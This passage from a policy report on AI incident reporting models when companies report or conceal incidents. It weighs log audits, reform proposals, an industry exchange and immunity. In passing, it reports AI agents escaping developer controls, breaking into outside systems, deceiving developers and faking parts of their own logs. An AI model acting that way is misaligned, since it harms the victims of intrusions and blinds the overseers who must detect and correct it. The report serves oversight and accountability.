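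| Regulators will receive few near misses unless a law requires them, auditors look for them or someone protects the people who report them | 80% | Developers volunteer more near misses than harmful incidents to a state that does none of this |
| Raising the maximum fine without improving detection will barely change the number of reports | 70% | Reports double after a state raises its fine and changes nothing else |
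| The EU's AI Office will receive more reports than California about the same developers | 75% | California receives as many or more in the same year |
| The first independent audit of a developer's logs will show that its own incident system had captured less than half of the incidents found | 70% | The system had captured half or more |

The first prediction is mostly about the definition of a reportable incident. Three of California's four categories require harm, and Cal OES has said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) predicts that "most incidents will go unreported" under the state laws. It also argues that the remaining category, deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, is circular. A company often cannot know whether an event shows increased risk until someone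 has investigated, but the report is supposed to prompt the investigation.

A very low count would therefore be weak evidence about compliance. Suppose developers knew of 200 losses of control in 2026, 1% met the definition, and companies reported half of those. California would receive one report, compared with two under perfect compliance. If the state's summary omits the number to protect companies' identities, nobody outside the government will be able to check the prediction.

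Publicity should increase AI incident reports as it does drug reports, but probably for a different reason. Patients who read about a drug may blame it for symptoms they would have had anyway, whereas developers who read about an escaped agent search their own logs, so the extra reports would describe real events. According to Flores, Anthropic was not looking through its logs until OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic announced its own break-ins nine days later. A rise in reports would still not mean that models had become more dangerous, which analysts could check by sorting reports by the date of the event instead of the date of disclosure. Publicity could also reduce reporting by attracting lawsuits that make companies more cautious.

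Near misses are likely to be the largest group of missing reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is up to 300 near misses for every harmful event, though these ratios may not hold for AI. The state laws cover only some deception by models, and people outside the company are unlikely to know about the rest. The main evidence against this prediction is that OpenAI already publishes cases of harmless misbehaviour without any promise of immunity. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and publishing some does not oblige it to report the others to a regulator.

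### What a $1 million fine does

The decision model from earlier in the report compares the cost of reporting with the expected cost of silence. Take a company with a reportable incident in California and suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that reporting has three costs:

- Lawyers and staff time cost $50,000.
- The report has a 30% chance of leading to a separate $1 million fine, because it reveals that the company broke its own safety framework. That costs $300,000 on average.
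- The report raises the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by two percentage points, which costs $1 million on average.

Reporting therefore costs $1.35 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone discovers the incident. The company then faces the same $1.3 million in other fines and lawsuits, plus $1 million for failing to report. The expected cost of silence is 0.1 × $2.3 million, or $230,000, and the fine for failing to report makes up only $100,000 of that.

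California would have to raise the fine to $12.2 million, or the chance of discovery to about 59%, to make reporting cheaper than not reporting. A $3 million fine, the maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, would raise the expected cost of not reporting to only $430,000.

If a company has broken no framework and expects no lawsuit, the same fine is enough to make it report, because reporting costs $50,000 and staying silent costs $100,000. Small fines may therefore bring in reports of the least embarrassing incidents while the worst stay hidden, and a regulator who judged the system by the number of reports would not notice.

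This could be too pessimistic, because employees may want to obey the law whatever the cost, and exposure can hurt a company far more than a fine, as when Cruise lost its permits. If customers leaving over a cover-up would cost the company another $20 million, the expected cost of silence would be $2.23 million, more than the cost of reporting. But this result depends on the assumed 10% chance of being caught, which nobody has measured. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For an incident that stayed inside the company, the true chance may be well below 10%.

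European fines are much larger. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, a 10% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €30 million, more than 20 times the cost of reporting in the example. A company trying to minimize its expected costs should therefore report even doubtful cases to the AI Office.

The EU AI Act's wording may limit what companies have to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's drafters defined a serious incident for finished AI systems and did not adapt the definition when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" in that definition seems to mean physical objects, so the wording alone might not cover an attack on a company's servers. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not tell the AI Office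 about its agents' intrusion into the software repository RubyGems in May 2026, and has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian health portal in June. Both incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to fine companies in August, so they do not show how companies will respond to the threat of fines.

### An audit of logs

Chart review showed how much hospitals had missed, and auditing logs could show how much AI developers miss. The audit would need a different method, because incidents are probably much rarer per task than harm is per patient. Reviewers found 299 harm events in the charts of 770 Medicare patients. If a company's agents completed 10 million tasks a month and 100 of them involved an incident, a random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain 0.1 incidents on average, so reviewers would usually find none.

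Auditors could instead use triggers, as many hospital researchers do. Software would scan all 10 million logs for clues such as a connection to an unapproved address, a password the task did not require, or a gap in the record. If it flagged 1,000 tasks and reviewers confirmed 80 incidents, the auditors could check how many of the 80 were in the company's own incident files and how many the company had reported to a regulator.

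Such an audit would measure reporting well but give only a rough idea of the total number of incidents. Even if reviewers read another 10,000 unflagged logs and found no incidents, the remaining logs could still contain up to about 3,000, allowing only for sampling error. (If three in every 10,000 logs contained an incident, a sample of 10,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time.) Agents have also faked parts of their own logs, so auditors would need records that agents cannot alter, such as those of an outside firewall.

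The forecast that developers will have captured less than half of the incidents auditors find is extrapolated from the inspector general's two hospital samples. Developers could capture a larger share because they can monitor agents continuously. Their share could also be overstated if auditors use the developers' own triggers, which would mostly flag incidents the developers already knew about.

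### Which reforms does the evidence support?

Most reformers want developers to report more kinds of event. GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandates cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. LawAI's recommended amendments to California's law would replace most of its judgements about risk with events that a company can observe. Developers would have to report the theft of unreleased model weights, a model's escape from its developer's controls, or a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, whether or not anyone is hurt. They would also have to report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety.

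The older record strongly supports defining reportable incidents by observable criteria. Hospital staff missed most events because they did not see them as reportable, and carmakers and companies with data breaches exploited loose wording. A wide definition is not enough, though. Pennsylvania's definition covered every harm event, but most went unreported because hospitals had never recorded them. LawAI therefore adds a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company cannot comply by failing to look for them. The hospital evidence supports this part of the proposal more than any other, and existing state laws impose such a duty only indirectly.

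Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend at first requiring reports only of narrowly defined, very serious events, letting people report lesser harms voluntarily, and widening the mandate as the agency learns to use the data. They worry that broad rules will overwhelm officials with poor reports, which is roughly what happened when robotaxi operators had to report low-speed bumps. That worry is less convincing for frontier developers, since five companies that each sent 200 reports a year would produce 1,000, while NASA expects about 126,000 a year from aviation. Overload would be a serious problem if the mandate covered every business that uses AI.

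Gailmard's team also wants regulators to have data on how much people use each model, because reports alone cannot show how common a failure is. If regulators knew how many tasks agents complete, they could at least tell whether a rise in incidents reflects more use or more dangerous models.

Voluntary reporting could supplement a mandate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that mandatory, voluntary and public reports follow a common standard. The wildlife figure supports combining sources, since several caught more than one would have. Customers are also more likely to complain to a business than to the state. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, people with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Requiring businesses to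 forward serious complaints, as drug makers must, would be a practical way to reach these cases.

Proposals differ more on who should investigate. GovAI and CSET want independent investigations of serious incidents, and CSET proposes a dedicated agency. LawAI would instead let Cal OES demand records and testimony and publish its findings. Wei and Heim found that one system rarely succeeds at both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine will not speak freely. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate anyone. The aviation record favours their view, since NASA received about ten times as many reports as the FAA, although other things changed at the same time.

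When companies must report incidents, investigators probably need legal powers more than a friendly reputation. METR and Redwood, for example, could examine only the part of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI let them see. An agency that could compel evidence but not impose fines would be a reasonable compromise. It would have to limit what it shared with prosecutors, because otherwise companies would treat it as a prosecutor.

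McGregor advises firms to collect incident data and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This might persuade cautious firms to learn from their failures, but it could also leave fewer plain accounts of what went wrong for anyone else to read. LawAI's proposal that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years would guard against this. Every estimate of underreporting has depended on records that existed whether or not anyone filed a report, so rules on preserving evidence should take priority over rules on how reports are worded.

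McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because officials already know how to collect data on software vulnerabilities and companies resist it less. Evidence on data breaches suggests that such mandates can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% in states that made companies report breaches to the attorney general. Security is also a good place to begin because the victim can often see the attack too. But a mandate limited to security incidents would miss a model that deceived its developer without affecting anyone else's computer.

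### The industry's own proposal

Companies have drafted a voluntary system that follows much of this advice. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposal from an alliance of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Members would report when an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses.

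The timetable resembles the EU's. A member would warn the affected organisation as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its fixes within 90 days. Members would have to report an attack even if the agent believed its target was a simulation. They would also keep the agent's instructions, actions and credentials as evidence. The software that surrounds an agent and monitors everything it does is like a flight recorder, according to Justin Boitano of Nvidia.

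The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) traces the idea to NASA's aviation reporting system, but SAFE lacks two of that system's main features, a safe harbour and a public body like NASA to receive the reports. Governments could take part only as observers without control. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who once reported his own airspace violation to NASA, argues in a CircleID article that the lack of a public body would reduce SAFE's legitimacy. He also wants the lessons from reports to be public by default, while the reports stay confidential.

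Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" to the idea. But Nvidia is a sponsor, and a company can agree with a draft without reporting anything. The railways' experience suggests that many companies would stay out, and those with the most to report have the strongest reason to stay out. The Linux Foundation names Hugging Face as a contributor, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. SAFE's definitions are worth copying into law, but because it is voluntary, it is unlikely to show how much frontier developers leave unreported.

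### Should companies get immunity?

Several researchers think developers will not be candid without legal protection. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly and openly from punitive enforcement, unless they had been wilfully negligent. GovAI recommends trial safe harbours. LawAI raises the possibility of a full safe harbour in Europe but also suggests a milder version, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

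The best-developed public case against immunity concerns a broader protection, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, which would have freed frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. In return, a developer would only have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the bill covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI backed the bill, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee in May 2026.

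Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objects to the legal standard. She says a company engaged in a highly dangerous activity is normally liable for the harm whatever its state of mind, and that proving a developer intended an AI system's harm would be very hard. Almost no victim could therefore win. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objects that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting "a very weak requirement". He thinks the law should move in the opposite direction and has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to do that. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with OpenAI and backed a rival bill with an incident reporting system, though that doesn't make its objection wrong.

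The argument behind these objections is that a developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test carefully, and that immunity removes that reason and leaves victims to bear the losses. Liability also matters more when other controls are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop that gives force to a developer's other duties.

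Flores adds a reason specific to AI. Pilots get immunity from a regulator that can often see their mistakes on radar, whereas the public has usually learned of AI incidents when companies chose to disclose them. He also doubts that legislators could persuade voters to accept immunity after the summer's escapes. A promise of immunity gives a company little reason to disclose an incident if it expects nobody to catch it, although companies might reply that poor visibility is the reason to reward disclosure.

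The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because these opponents were not attacking a narrow promise made in return for incident reports. A law can waive the regulator's fines, keep the report out of court, or cancel the victims' claims. The table applies each protection to the invented company from the example above.

| Change to the law | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
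|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.35 million | $230,000 | Silence |
| Waive fines for violations that the report reveals | $1.05 million | $230,000 | Silence |
| Bar victims from using the report in lawsuits | $350,000 | $230,000 | Silence |
| Waive those fines and bar use in lawsuits | $50,000 | $230,000 | Report |
| Bar use in lawsuits and raise the chance of discovery to 20% | $350,000 | $460,000 | Report |
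| Cancel victims' claims whether or not the company reports | $350,000 | $130,000 | Silence |

The last row resembles the Illinois bill. Victims lose the most under it, and the company is still better off saying nothing because it is protected whether or not it reports. The opponents are right about that kind of immunity. Keeping the report out of court is easier to defend, since victims could still sue and use the logs, witnesses and other evidence. They would lose the report, but without the protection the company might never write it. American hospitals already have similar protection for what they send to patient safety organisations. In this example, keeping reports out of court and using audits to double the chance of discovery together make reporting cheaper than silence, without waiving any fines.

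There is little evidence that company-wide immunity works. The successes in aviation involved individual pilots and controllers, and Southwest kept flying uninspected aircraft after using a disclosure programme for airlines. Gailmard and colleagues list the legal protections in 11 reporting systems. In two FDA systems, manufacturers must report, but the protection from civil lawsuits covers health workers who report voluntarily. The vaccine system is the only one they list as protecting manufacturers, and it is a special case because a public fund compensates many people injured by vaccines. A trial of narrow protection for AI companies is reasonable, but legislators should not offer it in place of audits.

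The case for protecting staff is much stronger, and the objections about victims don't apply to it. An engineer who connected a test environment to the internet by mistake knows things that the logs may not record, such as what she thought the setting did. She is the closest equivalent to a pilot who misread a chart. California's whistleblower rules were written for safety employees who disclose a danger that the company is hiding, and they don't guarantee that the engineer will keep her job after admitting her mistake.

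A state cannot copy the FAA's waiver directly, because engineers have no licence to suspend and it is their employer who can punish them. Legislators could instead forbid AI companies to discipline employees for honest mistakes they report promptly, with exceptions for recklessness and sabotage like those in aviation. Companies could also make this promise now, without a new law. This protection would bring more incidents to the company's attention, whereas most hospital incidents were never reported even internally. Whether the company then told the state would still depend on audits and clear definitions.
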